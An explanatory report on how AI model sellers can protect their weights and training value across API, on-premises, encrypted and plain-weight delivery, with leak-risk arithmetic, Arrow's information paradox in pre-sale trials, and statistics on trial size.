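# Protecting a model's weights and training value when it is sold or delivered to a customer

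## What a seller of a model has to lose

An AI model sold today, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, computers set the weights by running the model on an enormous amount of text or other data, measuring how far its outputs are from the right ones, and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this for weeks or months. The weights and the architecture, which is the fixed plan for how the numbers combine, are enough to run the model. During inference, when the model is run, a language model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the computer reads the weights without changing them.

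Two other operations are common in the trade. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on a smaller body of data, such as a law firm's contracts, that adapts an existing model to a particular job. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 500 billion weights takes up one terabyte at 16 bits per weight and 250 gigabytes at four. The rounding lowers quality somewhat, though less than one might expect. RAND, an American research organisation, advised developers in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* to assume that a thief who took only four bits of each weight could still have a model that performs well.

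A seller spends heavily to train a model that someone else can copy for almost nothing. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, puts the cost of training the most capable models at hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering. Over a line that carries one gigabit per second, a terabyte of weights takes a little over two hours to copy, and a four-bit version of the same model takes about half an hour. Whoever holds the copy still needs chips to run it, but RAND estimated in 2024 that this cost under half a cent per thousand tokens. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes the weights as holding the whole investment in a compact form that a competitor could use at negligible marginal cost.

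### The file and the behaviour

A seller of a model has two assets to lose, the weights and the customers, and can lose either one while keeping the other.

The seller of a model can lose its weights or its training value. The weights are a file that the seller can keep secret, but once the file is on the open internet, the seller can't make it secret again. The training value is what data, computing and research have contributed to the model's behaviour. The seller can't keep this hidden, because customers pay for the behaviour. A customer who buys a million answers can train another model on them, which is called distillation. Companies often distil their own models to get smaller, cheaper versions, but disputes arise when a company distils a rival's model against the rival's terms.

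Such a quarrel broke out in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released its model Kimi K3. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, the US Treasury Secretary and the director of the White House science office both described distilling American models as stealing. The same newsletter acknowledged that nobody knows how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation and how much from Moonshot's own ingenuity. Any seller who suspects that its model has been distilled will face the same difficulty. An investigator might find a stolen file on a disk, but would have to judge how much of a model's behaviour was copied.

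How much a seller has to protect depends on where the model came from. RAND points out that securing particular copies of a model is useless once its developer has published the weights. A seller who fine-tuned a public model therefore needs to protect only the adjusted weights and the private data used to adjust them.

A seller that loses a model's weights also loses control over how the model is used. Many of a model's safeguards are in the weights, and *AI Security Priorities* warns that a thief could remove them and distribute the unrestricted version. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and close accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains how much harder this is when people run a model on their own hardware. Buyers of a local copy have the same freedom, so a seller has to consider this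 loss of control even if nobody steals the weights.

### Four ways to lose it

**Someone copies the file.** Each new place a model is delivered to is another place it can be stolen from. During training, the weights change constantly and stay on a few closely managed machines. Jain and colleagues note that after a sale, the finished weights go out to many rented machines, often in other companies' data centres, and stay in memory for as long as the service runs.

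A model's large file size makes it harder to steal remotely. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) models an attacker who has already broken into the server and reached the unencrypted weights, and must then send them out over the network undetected. Defenders can slow this down by limiting output. RAND suggested allowing each approved researcher one gigabyte a month, with a ceiling of perhaps 50 accounts. A thief who controlled all 50 would need 20 months to remove a one-terabyte model, but only five months if it were compressed to four bits per weight. RAND also thought that a quarter of the weights might be useful to a thief if the model is a mixture of experts, a design in which different parts handle different tokens. The compression study assumes that a partial copy is worth far less than a full one, but RAND's caution seems the better guide for a defender. RAND advised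 treating the file as no more than a tenth of its actual size, which cuts the 20 months to two.

None of this helps against someone who can plug a USB drive into the machine, and the compression study's threat model excludes such people.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had already counted at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, Meta's Llama in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. In both cases, the company had given the weights to outsiders it chose, and they leaked from there without a break-in. These leaks are more instructive for a seller than the absence of confirmed thefts, because a seller also gives weights to outsiders.

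**Someone rebuilds the model from its answers.** The usual method is distillation, which trains another model on the answers. Model extraction in the strict sense tries to recover the weights themselves. Each answer reveals a little about the weights, so enough answers might determine them. The experts RAND interviewed ranged from thinking extraction very easy to thinking it obviously infeasible, and the large number of weights makes it harder. Either method needs only an account on the seller's API, the interface through which customers send inputs and get answers back, so the seller may at first mistake the person for a good customer.

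**A trial before the sale can give too much away.** Buyers reasonably want to try a model on their own work, but the trial can give them what they would have paid for. This is an example of what economists call Arrow's information paradox. Suppose an insurer needs 50,000 old claims sorted and the trial allows 50,000 queries. The insurer can sort every claim during the trial, then use the results to fine-tune a cheaper model. If the seller ships the weights for the trial, the insurer also has the file before signing anything.

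**A customer's staff or supplier passes access on.** The best-known case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but kept from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting security holes. About 40 invited companies received it, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), citing Bloomberg in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, a handful of people in a private Discord chat gained access on the day of the announcement. One of them worked for a contractor to Anthropic. The group guessed where the model was by combining that person's access with knowledge of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from the AI training start-up Mercor. They were still using the model two weeks later, though reportedly not for cyberattacks.

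According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access reached its core systems or went beyond the vendor's environment. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, adds that Anthropic said it had revoked the access. These are a company's early statements about its own breach, so they warrant some caution, but no account of the incident mentions the weights being copied. The breach was embarrassing because restricted access was the product's selling point, but unlike the Llama leak, it could be reversed by cutting off the outsiders' access. David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought such a breach was nearly inevitable, because giving 40 companies access probably meant giving it to thousands of people. He also claimed that China must have the model, but that is a guess.

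Suppliers create the same risk on a larger scale. SecurityWeek reported that in May 2026 hackers got into a cloud account belonging to Braintrust, a company that tests and monitors AI applications, and probably reached the keys its customers use to call AI models. Braintrust told the customers to replace them. Criminals resell access through stolen keys, and the account holder gets the bill. The Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, cites research by Google's threat analysts, who found that this can cost victims up to $100,000 in a day.

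Later that year there was a similar case at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 companies, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026). On 6 October 2026 Fireworks found someone using its internal credentials, and it told customers that it saw no sign of access to their models or datasets. On 24 October intruders returned through an outside cloud provider that hosted its development machines. Fireworks then revised its account, saying it had found impact on "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for a limited set of customers, as quoted in TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. 林 describes the last item as incomplete model weights. Fireworks believes the intruders wanted model access to resell, and neither report mentions the theft of a finished model.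 Still, intruders who apparently wanted something else reached customers' weights, and the company's first statement to those customers was wrong.

### Who does it, and in whose building

Most discussion of the people behind such losses still uses terms from RAND's 2024 report. RAND interviewed more than 30 specialists, listed 38 ways of reaching a model's weights, and sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity". OC1 covers amateurs, OC2 professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort, OC3 criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal insiders, OC4 the routine operations of leading state agencies, and OC5 the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority. Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to these classes, so a system at SL3 can probably stop OC3 attackers. RAND judged SL5 impossible at the time. Google DeepMind's safety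 framework later used the scale to recommend protection from about SL2 to about SL4, depending on what a model can do, though AI Lab Watch, a critic of the companies' safety plans, found no detail behind the recommendation. A task force at the Institute for Security and Technology, with more than 50 participants, is working out how to reach SL5. A sequel from RAND extends the levels to research know-how, which is harder to contain than weights because it is in documents, conversations and people's heads.

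RAND wrote its advice for developers protecting their own premises, though it lists "on-premises deployment", where a separate organisation runs the model, as one of five settings that need protection. Its SL3 benchmark bars third-party services from accessing the weights, and SL4 keeps third parties away from the machines that hold them. A seller who installs a model in a hospital's server room breaks both rules. The hospital controls the guards and the visitor log, and its administrators have the physical access that RAND's measures try to deny to strangers. Customers have sound reasons to want this arrangement. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, mentions data protection in healthcare and finance, but also notes that the developer can see less of how people use the model.

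What each kind of person can reach therefore depends on who holds the weights.

| Who | If the seller runs the model | If the customer holds unencrypted weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rival company | Answers, through a paid or trial account; enough to attempt distillation | The file, if the rival is the customer or can buy it from someone on the customer's staff |
| Careless employee | Keys and passwords, good until the seller cancels them | A stray copy on a laptop, a backup or a shared drive |
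| Contractor or supplier | The customer's access, and perhaps its stored prompts and answers | The machines where the file sits |
| State agency | The file, after breaking into the seller or recruiting an insider | The file, from whichever customer is easiest to break into |

The bottom row should worry a seller with many customers. RAND lists extra, less secure copies among the ways around an organisation's main defences, and it warns that spending on defending one route does not make up for neglecting another. A developer that reaches SL4 on its own systems but delivers the same weights to 30 companies can be about as safe against a determined state as the least secure of the 30.

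## Choosing how to deliver the model

The number of sites that hold a model's weights depends on how the seller delivers the model. The seller can keep the weights on its own servers and answer queries from there, give the customer the weights file, or choose an option in between. The table lists these options roughly in order of how much the seller gives up.

| Form | What the customer can read | What the seller can still switch off | Why buyers ask for it |
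| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| API | Answers, sometimes with token probabilities | Everything, for one customer or all of them | Nothing to install; always the newest model |
| Dedicated cloud instance | Answers | Everything | Data stays in a chosen country; steady speed |
| Seller-operated machines in the customer's building | Answers; staff can touch the hardware but do not administer it | The model and its updates, while the management link works | Data stays in the building; low latency |
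| Encrypted weights on the customer's own servers | Answers, and a file that is useless without its key | Future keys | The customer keeps its own hardware and administrators |
| On-device model | Answers and, with some effort, the file | Updates and online features | Works offline; responds at once |
| Plain weight transfer | Everything | Support and later versions | Air-gapped networks; free modification; independence from the seller |

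A dedicated cloud instance is a set of machines in a cloud provider's data centre reserved for one customer. An air-gapped network has no connection to the outside world, so a model on it can't contact the vendor's server for permission to run.

### Who runs the machine

The API row covers two arrangements, because the company that answers the queries need not be the one that trained the model. Anthropic sells its Claude models through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in both ways. In Amazon Bedrock, AWS operates the inference software, according to its documentation. In Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic operates it, and AWS handles only logins, permissions and billing. AWS (2026) notes that Claude Platform on AWS processes customers' data outside AWS's security boundary, and aims it at companies with no rule about which region their data must stay in. A bank that has such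 a rule will probably choose Bedrock, where Claude runs on machines that AWS manages, so the bank's rule about its own data also determines who looks after Anthropic's weights.

Either way, the supplier can turn the model off. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under an export control. Anthropic understood this to mean that no foreign national could use them, inside or outside the United States. *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI* (Page, 2026) quotes the company's announcement that it had to "abruptly disable" both models for all its customers. If Anthropic had shipped the weights, it could only have asked customers to stop using them. The drawback for customers was that they lost both models on a Friday evening because of an order that wasn't addressed to them.

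That evening helps explain why some buyers want more than an API. In a security blog post on what it calls AI sovereignty, AWS sorts customers' demands into data residency (where the data sits), limits on which operators can see the data, and independence (whether the customer can keep working if a supplier fails or withdraws). A seller can meet the first two demands and still be able to shut the model off, but it must give up that ability to provide full independence. It should therefore ask a buyer who wants "the model on our premises" which of these it needs. For example, a regulator's rule about where patient records may be stored doesn't require the hospital to possess the weights.

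Some buyers have other reasons to run a model in their own buildings. Amazon's *New AWS AI Factories transform customers’ existing infrastructure into high-performance AI environments* promotes low latency, a short delay between a request and the start of the response. This matters for speech or controlling machinery, but less for a chatbot that takes ten seconds to write its answer. TechTarget's *AWS AI Factories target hybrid cloud AI infrastructure* gives cost as another reason, and lists Oracle, HPE, Lenovo and Dell among the companies selling comparable equipment.

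Companies that must run models on their own premises are often limited to models they build themselves or open ones that anyone can download, according to NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*. New open models keep arriving. At its December 2026 conference, Amazon announced Ergo, an open-weight model for software engineering (Amazon, *2026 AWS re:Invent News Brief*, 2026). A seller that offers its model only on its own servers therefore loses these buyers to free competitors, which is the main argument for the options in the lower half of the table.

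Sellers can encrypt the weights to win back buyers without having to trust them. The customer's server receives the decryption key only after its hardware has proved what software it is running. According to NVIDIA, the model's owner fears that server administrators will copy the weights, the data's owner fears that the model's supplier will misuse its records, and the administrators fear that the supplied software is malicious. In September 2026 OPAQUE released a draft standard called Weight Custody Manifest, which lets a seller attach conditions to the release of its weights and withdraw access later if the conditions change. Withdrawing access doesn't recover weights that someone has already extracted from the hardware. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports that the standard is in demand because customers increasingly insist on running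 valuable models on infrastructure they control, and the seller has no technical means of enforcing the contract once the weights have left.

An on-device model runs on a phone, laptop or car. The device's owner controls the hardware, and a determined owner can often extract the model file from storage or memory, even if the seller has encrypted it. Theft usually does less harm, though, because the model has to be small. For example, three billion weights at four bits each take up 1.5 gigabytes, which a phone can hold. A seller can put a small model on the device and keep its large one on its own servers, so that extracting the file exposes only the small one.

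### o3 at Los Alamos

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its o-series models, which reason at length before answering, on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Los Alamos is one of the three US laboratories that look after the country's nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) named o1 "or another o-series model" and Microsoft as a partner. The laboratory planned to move Venado to a classified network and share it with researchers from the other two laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. By 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) had announced that Venado was on that network and running o3. Venado has 2,560 NVIDIA chips of the type that the model runs on. The planned research subjects included the ageing of plutonium and defences against biological threats.

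OpenAI couldn't serve these researchers through its public API, because a classified network has no route to its public servers. It therefore loses most of the protections of a hosted model. It can't count queries, close a suspicious account or push out a corrected version from its own offices. According to its announcement, it still has a say in how the laboratories use the model, because OpenAI researchers with security clearances consult on AI safety and the partners selectively review the uses. Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory explained in these announcements how the weights reached the machine, or whether the laboratory's administrators can read them, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI simply handed over the weights or added some protection. A prudent seller would plan as if the customer could read the weights.

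Even on that assumption, the risk looks reasonable, because few customers are better guarded. The people who use Venado hold clearances, and anyone who took a file off the network would commit a serious crime. A nuclear weapons laboratory also attracts the most capable foreign agencies, which RAND classes as OC5, but they would presumably target the plutonium research before the model.

OpenAI had also limited its exposure, perhaps unintentionally, by delivering a model that it would soon surpass. Between the agreement and the installation, o3 had replaced o1 as the obvious choice. By the day of the August announcement, OpenAI had been selling GPT-5 for three weeks, so a spy who copied the file that day would have got a very good model, but not OpenAI's best.

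The laboratory is a poor precedent for ordinary sales because most customers can't provide guards of that quality, and most sellers don't have staff with security clearances to send.

### Claude and GPT in the customer's data centre

In December 2025 AWS announced a more commercial arrangement called AI Factories, offering to install its own AI machines in a customer's data centre (AWS, 2025). On 2 December 2026 it extended the offer to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Until then, according to Infobae, Claude had run only on servers operated by Anthropic or by cloud providers such as AWS.

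The customer supplies the floor space, electricity and cooling. AWS supplies the chips (its own Trainium or NVIDIA's), network, storage and software, and operates them to the same standards as its own data centres. Anthropic and OpenAI supply the models. The customer's employees send prompts through the same Bedrock interface as in the cloud. The capacity serves that customer alone, or a group it chooses, such as the agencies in a national AI programme. The customer has only API access to the models, and ENTER.CO's *Claude en centros de datos* emphasises that this isn't a download of the model.

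Unlike the Los Alamos deployment, AI Factories stay connected to the outside. HeadTopics' *AWSがAnthropicやOpenAIのAIモデルをオンプレミスで提供開始、自社のデータセンター内で最先端AIを実行可能に* (2026), summarising an article about a diagram that Anthropic published, reports that inference, automated safety checks and stored data stay in the customer's building, while system management and software updates pass through an AWS region elsewhere. DonanımHaber's *Şirketler artık yapay zeka modellerini kendi veri merkezlerinde çalıştırabilecek* (2026) reports that AWS will also deliver new Claude models as they become available in its regions. If AWS can install new models over this connection, it can presumably remove old ones too. That is reassuring for Anthropic, but it makes this kind of AI Factory unsuitable for a buyer who needs an air gap or fears a repeat of June 2026.

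Almost all the published promises concern the customer's data. AWS says on its product page that its Nitro System, the hardware and firmware that isolate its servers, is designed so that no one, including AWS, can access the customer's sensitive workloads. Computertrends' *AWS nasadí modely Claude přímo v datacentrech zákazníků* describes the new version, Nitro v7, and a policy called Zero Operator Access, which is meant to keep both AWS operators and the model's maker away from customers' data. AWS also promises that neither it nor the model makers will train on that data. These are the companies' own assurances. AWS says elsewhere that the security firm NCC Group validated the Nitro design, but that review predates Nitro v7.

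AWS promises nothing about the weights on its product page, and it has little reason to, since the page is for customers and the weights belong to someone else. The closest thing to a public commitment is AWS's claim, which both ENTER.CO and Clubic's *Pour la première fois, Claude d'Anthropic peut tourner dans le data center* (2026) repeat, that AI Factories meet the security requirements Anthropic set for placing its models on other companies' premises. The reports don't explain what those requirements are. Infobae, citing TechCrunch, adds that Nitro v7 was one of the reasons Anthropic agreed to allow Claude to run outside its usual environments. This makes technical sense, because a system that locks out AWS's own administrators can also lock out the customer's, who have no administrator account. But the customer controls the building, so a seller who wants to copy this arrangement should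 ask for commitments about physical access and about what happens to a disk or chip when a technician replaces it.

Technicians also add a security risk. Larry Carvalho, an analyst, told TechTarget at the 2025 launch that somebody has to go to the customer's data centre to install and maintain the hardware, and that Amazon has partners who do this for a similar product. The Mythos breach began with access that belonged to one worker at a contractor, and each AI Factory adds a few more such workers.

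The promises about customers' data also make it harder for the seller to detect distillation. A company that answers queries on its own servers can look through them for signs of it. If Anthropic really cannot see what an AI Factory customer asks, it has to rely on automated checks on site. Such an installation may protect the weights well but leave the training value more exposed than an ordinary API would.

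The first interested customers show what a seller gets in exchange. Akbank, a large Turkish bank, must follow local rules about where its systems and data are located. Forlex, a Brazilian company that makes software for lawyers, has clients who are bound by confidentiality, and many of them need their data kept in their own data centres. Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company, is still exploring the idea and weighing the economics. Amazon's announcement gave no prices, according to Infobae, so outsiders can't tell how much more these customers will pay than ordinary Bedrock customers.

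### When delivering the weights is worth it

Delivering the weights makes sense for a seller only if the added margin is greater than the chance of a leak multiplied by the value a leak would destroy. The added margin is what the seller earns by delivering the weights, minus what it would have earned from the same customers through an API. If the law forbids a bank to send its data out and no hosted form satisfies the regulator, the seller's entire margin on that bank counts. If a customer would have accepted an API, only the extra fee for delivering the weights counts.

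Sellers tend to underestimate the chance of a leak because they consider one customer at a time. If each of 50 customers independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.605. That leaves a 39.5% chance of at least one leak within the year. The same formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is each customer's chance of leaking and n is the number of customers, gives the following results under other assumptions.

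| Customers with the weights | 0.1% yearly chance each | 1% yearly chance each | 5% yearly chance each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 for a year | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 for a year | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 50 for a year | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 50 for three years | 14% | 78% | Over 99.9% |

Nobody knows which column is right, because the leaks of Llama and a Mistral model are too few to estimate a leak rate. A seller should try at least two columns and see whether its decision changes.

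Suppose that a leak would cost the seller $200 million in future sales. With a 1% chance of a leak per customer, the expected loss for the year is 39.5% of that, or $79 million, which is $1.58 million for each of the 50 customers. The seller should deliver the weights if doing so would earn an extra $3 million per customer, but keep them on its own servers if it would earn only an extra $500,000.

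Customers differ widely from the average, however. If 49 customers already have the file, a fiftieth with a 1% chance of leaking it raises the total risk by only 0.6 percentage points, because there is a fair chance that someone else will leak it anyway. That customer needs to bring in $1.2 million to be worth the added risk. A fiftieth with a 20% chance raises the risk by 12 points and needs to bring in over $24 million. Turning away one or two such buyers may do more for the seller than any technical measure, and inspecting a buyer's security before the sale is cheap by comparison.

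Leaks at different customers may also not be independent. If all 50 customers use the same chips and software, one flaw can expose the model at all of them. A 5% yearly chance of a leak through such a shared flaw would raise the total risk for 50 customers only from 39.5% to 42.5%, but it would raise the risk for a seller with one customer from 1% to about 6%. A seller with few customers that relies on someone else's protection should therefore worry mainly about flaws in that protection, while a seller with many should worry mainly about leaks at individual customers.

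A leak does less damage as the model ages, because each new model from the seller or a rival makes the old weights less valuable, as happened to o3 within months. If the $200 million halves every six months, a leak in the first week costs nearly the full sum, and a leak in the last week of the year costs about $50 million. If the leak rate is constant and only the first leak counts, the expected loss over the year is V × λ/(λ + δ) × (1 − e^−(λ + δ)), where V is the initial value, λ the annual leak rate and δ the annual rate of decay. With λ at 0.503, which corresponds to the 39.5% above, and δ at 1.386, which corresponds to halving every six months, the expected loss is about $45 million, or $900,000 per customer. If the seller waits a year before delivering the same model, the expected loss per customer falls to about $230,000.

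A seller can offer its newest model through an API and deliver only the previous model's weights. The on-premises customer then gets a somewhat weaker model and may prefer an open model that is nearly as good. How far the delivered model can lag behind the newest one without losing customers depends on the free alternatives, which also improve every few months.

The seller can use the same arithmetic to decide how much to spend on protection. If encrypting the weights and checking the hardware cuts each customer's yearly chance of a leak from 1% to 0.2%, the yearly chance of at least one leak among 50 customers falls from 39.5% to 9.5%. If a leak would cost the seller $200 million and the model doesn't lose value as it ages, this protection saves $60 million a year in expected losses, or $1.2 million per customer, which justifies a lot of effort. For a seller who fine-tuned a public model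 and would lose only $2 million, it saves $12,000 per customer. Special hardware and the engineers to maintain it could easily cost more than that, so such a seller may do better to hand over the file with a good contract.

The rule counts only the seller's money. If a thief gets a model that is good at finding security holes, the theft can also harm people who aren't customers of the seller or the buyer. That danger can outlast the model's commercial value, since a two-year-old model that nobody would pay for can still be used to break into a hospital that hasn't updated its software. A seller of such a model should add these losses to the value at stake, even though it wouldn't have to pay for all of them.

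## Letting a buyer test the model before paying

Whichever form of delivery the seller chooses, the buyer will usually want a trial first, which raises Arrow's information paradox. The economist Kenneth Arrow wrote of information in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that "its value for the purchaser is not known until he has the information", and that by then he has acquired it for nothing. A cook can't prove that a secret recipe is good by showing it, because a buyer who has read it has no reason left to pay.

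Arrow thought the paradox would disappear if sellers could keep control of how others use their information. He expected the law to achieve this only in part, because using information productively reveals some of it and staff take it with them when they change jobs. Buyers would then base their offers on the average value of similar information they had bought before. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes how sellers with better-than-average information then refuse the average price and leave the market. For example, a hospital that has bought three disappointing diagnostic models will offer the price of a disappointing model for the fourth, and a company with a good one will sell elsewhere.

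A model is easier to sell than a recipe in one respect, because the seller can let buyers use it without showing it to them. During the trial, the weights stay on the seller's server, and only training value leaks through the model's answers. The seller can't escape the paradox entirely, but it can decide how many answers to give away.

### Three simple trades

*Gimme That Model!* (Amorós, Hafiz and colleagues, 2020) presents a hypothetical car maker buying a vision model that must work offline, so the seller must eventually hand over the model itself. It describes three ways of doing this without cryptography, and someone can cheat in each.

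**Pay first.** The buyer pays and the seller then sends the model. The seller can send a poor model, or nothing.

The seller can send the model first and have the buyer pay only if it works well on the buyer's data. But the buyer can then falsely claim that it didn't work and keep using it.

The buyer can send test questions to the seller, who returns the model's answers, and pay if they are good. The seller keeps the weights, but the buyer can't tell whether the model produced the answers. Amorós and colleagues worried that the seller might pay people to label the test images by hand. A dishonest seller today would more likely forward the questions to a better model from another company, which takes seconds and costs very little.

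Their own protocol adds homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on encrypted data without decrypting it, which the next section covers. The seller picks encryption settings that suit its model. The buyer checks that they are strong enough, creates a key and sends encrypted questions. The seller runs the model on them and returns encrypted answers that only the buyer can read. If the buyer likes the answers, it pays, receives the model and runs the same questions through it. If the answers differ, the buyer has evidence that the seller sent something else.

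The encryption stops the seller from faking the answers, because the seller can't read the questions. The buyer can expose a seller who delivers a different model by running the questions again or replaying the test. But the buyer has to pay before it can replay anything, so a cheated buyer has evidence but not a refund, and that evidence is much stronger if the seller signed the encrypted answers. The encrypted calculation is also usually an approximation of the real model, so an honest seller's answers can differ slightly, and the two companies have to agree in advance how much difference to allow. Amorós and colleagues acknowledge that the method is slow, although a company making a large one-off purchase may not mind waiting.

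### A practical trial

A seller can get much of this protection with ordinary tools. The seller hosts the model on its own server and gives the buyer a temporary account that limits the number of queries and the length of the answers. The server returns text without logits, the raw scores the model gives each possible next token, because logits make a model easier to copy. The buyer tests the model with questions from its own work that the seller has never seen, and keeps the correct answers to itself.

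Before the trial starts, the seller also sends the buyer a hash of the weights file. A hash is a short string that anyone can compute from a file, and it is 64 characters long for the widely used SHA-256 function. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The buyer can't work out the weights from the hash. When the file arrives, the buyer computes its hash and checks that it matches the one the seller sent.

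The matching hash proves that the seller delivered the file it had committed to, but not that the server ran that file during the trial. A dishonest seller could commit to a weak model and answer with a strong one, so the buyer still needs to rerun the trial questions on the delivered model. Language models normally pick each token partly at random, so the two companies should set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero for a few dozen questions and compare those answers directly. Different chips and software round numbers slightly differently, so a few mismatches don't prove fraud. If the seller plans to deliver a version quantised to four bits per weight, it should commit to that version and run it in the trial, because the 16-bit original may score higher.

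The seller should commit to a file before the buyer sends the test questions. Otherwise the seller could fine-tune the model on those questions, and the delivered model would pass the replay but do worse on everything else. The buyer can also hold back a few hundred questions and run them only on the delivered file. If the model scores lower on these than on the earlier questions by more than chance would explain, something is wrong. A seller who asks for another try with an improved model should get new questions.

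A customer who buys API access receives no model file to check. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes the risk of model substitution, where a provider advertises one model but serves another, such as a smaller one from the same family, on purpose or by accident. This is hard to detect because honest providers also change a model's output, for instance by choosing a different temperature or adding their own instructions to every request.

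The audit method *API-TAIL* (2026) checks for substitution by measuring how unlikely each response is under the advertised model. It first finds the one temperature that best fits the whole batch, which accounts for most of the legitimate differences, and then counts the responses that are still very unlikely. Too many of them suggest that another model wrote some of the answers. With 200 requests, costing under $0.16, it wrongly flagged honest providers at most 6.9% of the time across 26 endpoints. When a tenth of the requests went to a substitute, it detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. But when answers could run to 400 tokens, it almost never caught one substitute, the previous release of the same model served from the developer's own platform. The auditor also needs the advertised model's weights, so the method suits open models that many companies host. The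 customer of a closed model can only repeat its own test every few months and check whether the score has changed.

### How many questions a trial needs

If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains that the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score. For a score near 50%, 400 questions give a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so the interval extends about 5 points on each side. With 2,400 questions, it extends about 2 points. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many questions.

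| Questions | Margin for a score near 50% | Margin for a score near 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±5.9 points |
| 400 | ±4.9 points | ±2.9 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±1.9 points |
| 2,400 | ±2.0 points | ±1.2 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | ±0.6 points |

The formula is unreliable for small tests, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using it for fewer than a few hundred questions. If a model gets 19 out of 20 right, for example, the formula gives a range of about 85% to 105%.

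Buyers usually want to know whether the model is better than an alternative, such as a free open model. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the test should be large enough to detect the smallest difference that would change the decision. For example, if an insurer handles a million claims a year and loses $20 on each one that its software misfiles, each extra percentage point of accuracy is worth $200,000 a year. If the seller's model costs $600,000 a year more than running an open one, it has to be at least three points more accurate to justify the price, so the trial must be large enough to tell a three-point advantage from none.

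Miller recommends giving both models the same questions and comparing them question by question, which cancels out the effect of some questions being hard for every model. In his example, about 1,000 questions are enough to detect a three-point difference 80% of the time. This applies if the test removes the randomness in each model's answers. If it doesn't, his formula gives about 3,900 questions, using the variances from elsewhere in his paper.

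The buyer can reduce the number of questions from 3,900 to about 1,260 by asking each one ten times and averaging the answers, but this gives the buyer 12,600 answers from the seller's model. A buyer who pays experts to write questions would like to repeat them, while a seller who worries about copying would prefer 3,900 questions asked once.

Related questions also give less information than the same number of independent ones. Miller measured a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages and found that the true standard error was three times the estimate that treats the questions as independent. An insurer that asks ten questions about each of 240 claims has 2,400 questions but may have little more information than 240 independent ones would give. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report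 standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the same is true of a buyer's test, the buyer needs 1,100 to 2,500 questions to get the margin that 400 appear to give. The margins in the table are therefore minimums, and a 400-query trial can't confirm a seller's claim of a two-point lead. Even with a few thousand questions, a two-point gap is often noise, according to *evalci* (2026).

### When a useful trial is also a dangerous one

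These numbers are small beside the copying campaigns that companies have reported. Google described one that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini write out its full reasoning in languages other than English. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek's alleged share was the smallest, at more than 150,000 exchanges, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic accuses Deepseek, Moonshot, and MiniMax of stealing Claude's AI data*. A 2,400-question trial is 1.6% of that. The companies counted only the activity they detected, so these figures don't establish the minimum needed to copy something useful.

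A single trial no larger than a legitimate buyer needs therefore looks safe for a large general model, but an attacker can spread queries over many accounts. In the campaigns Anthropic described, the average account made only about 670 exchanges, fewer than many legitimate buyers need. Sixty-three trial accounts with 2,400 queries each could collect as much as DeepSeek allegedly did. A limit on each account won't stop this, so the seller also has to know who is behind each trial and whether any of those people are working together.

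Amorós and colleagues instead suggested selling only neural networks with more than 100 times as many weights as the buyer gets queries. They took the ratio from experiments published in 2016. For a language model with 7 billion weights, this rule would allow 70 million queries, over four times the total in the three campaigns Anthropic described. The rule may protect the weights, but it does little to stop a rival from training its own model on the answers.

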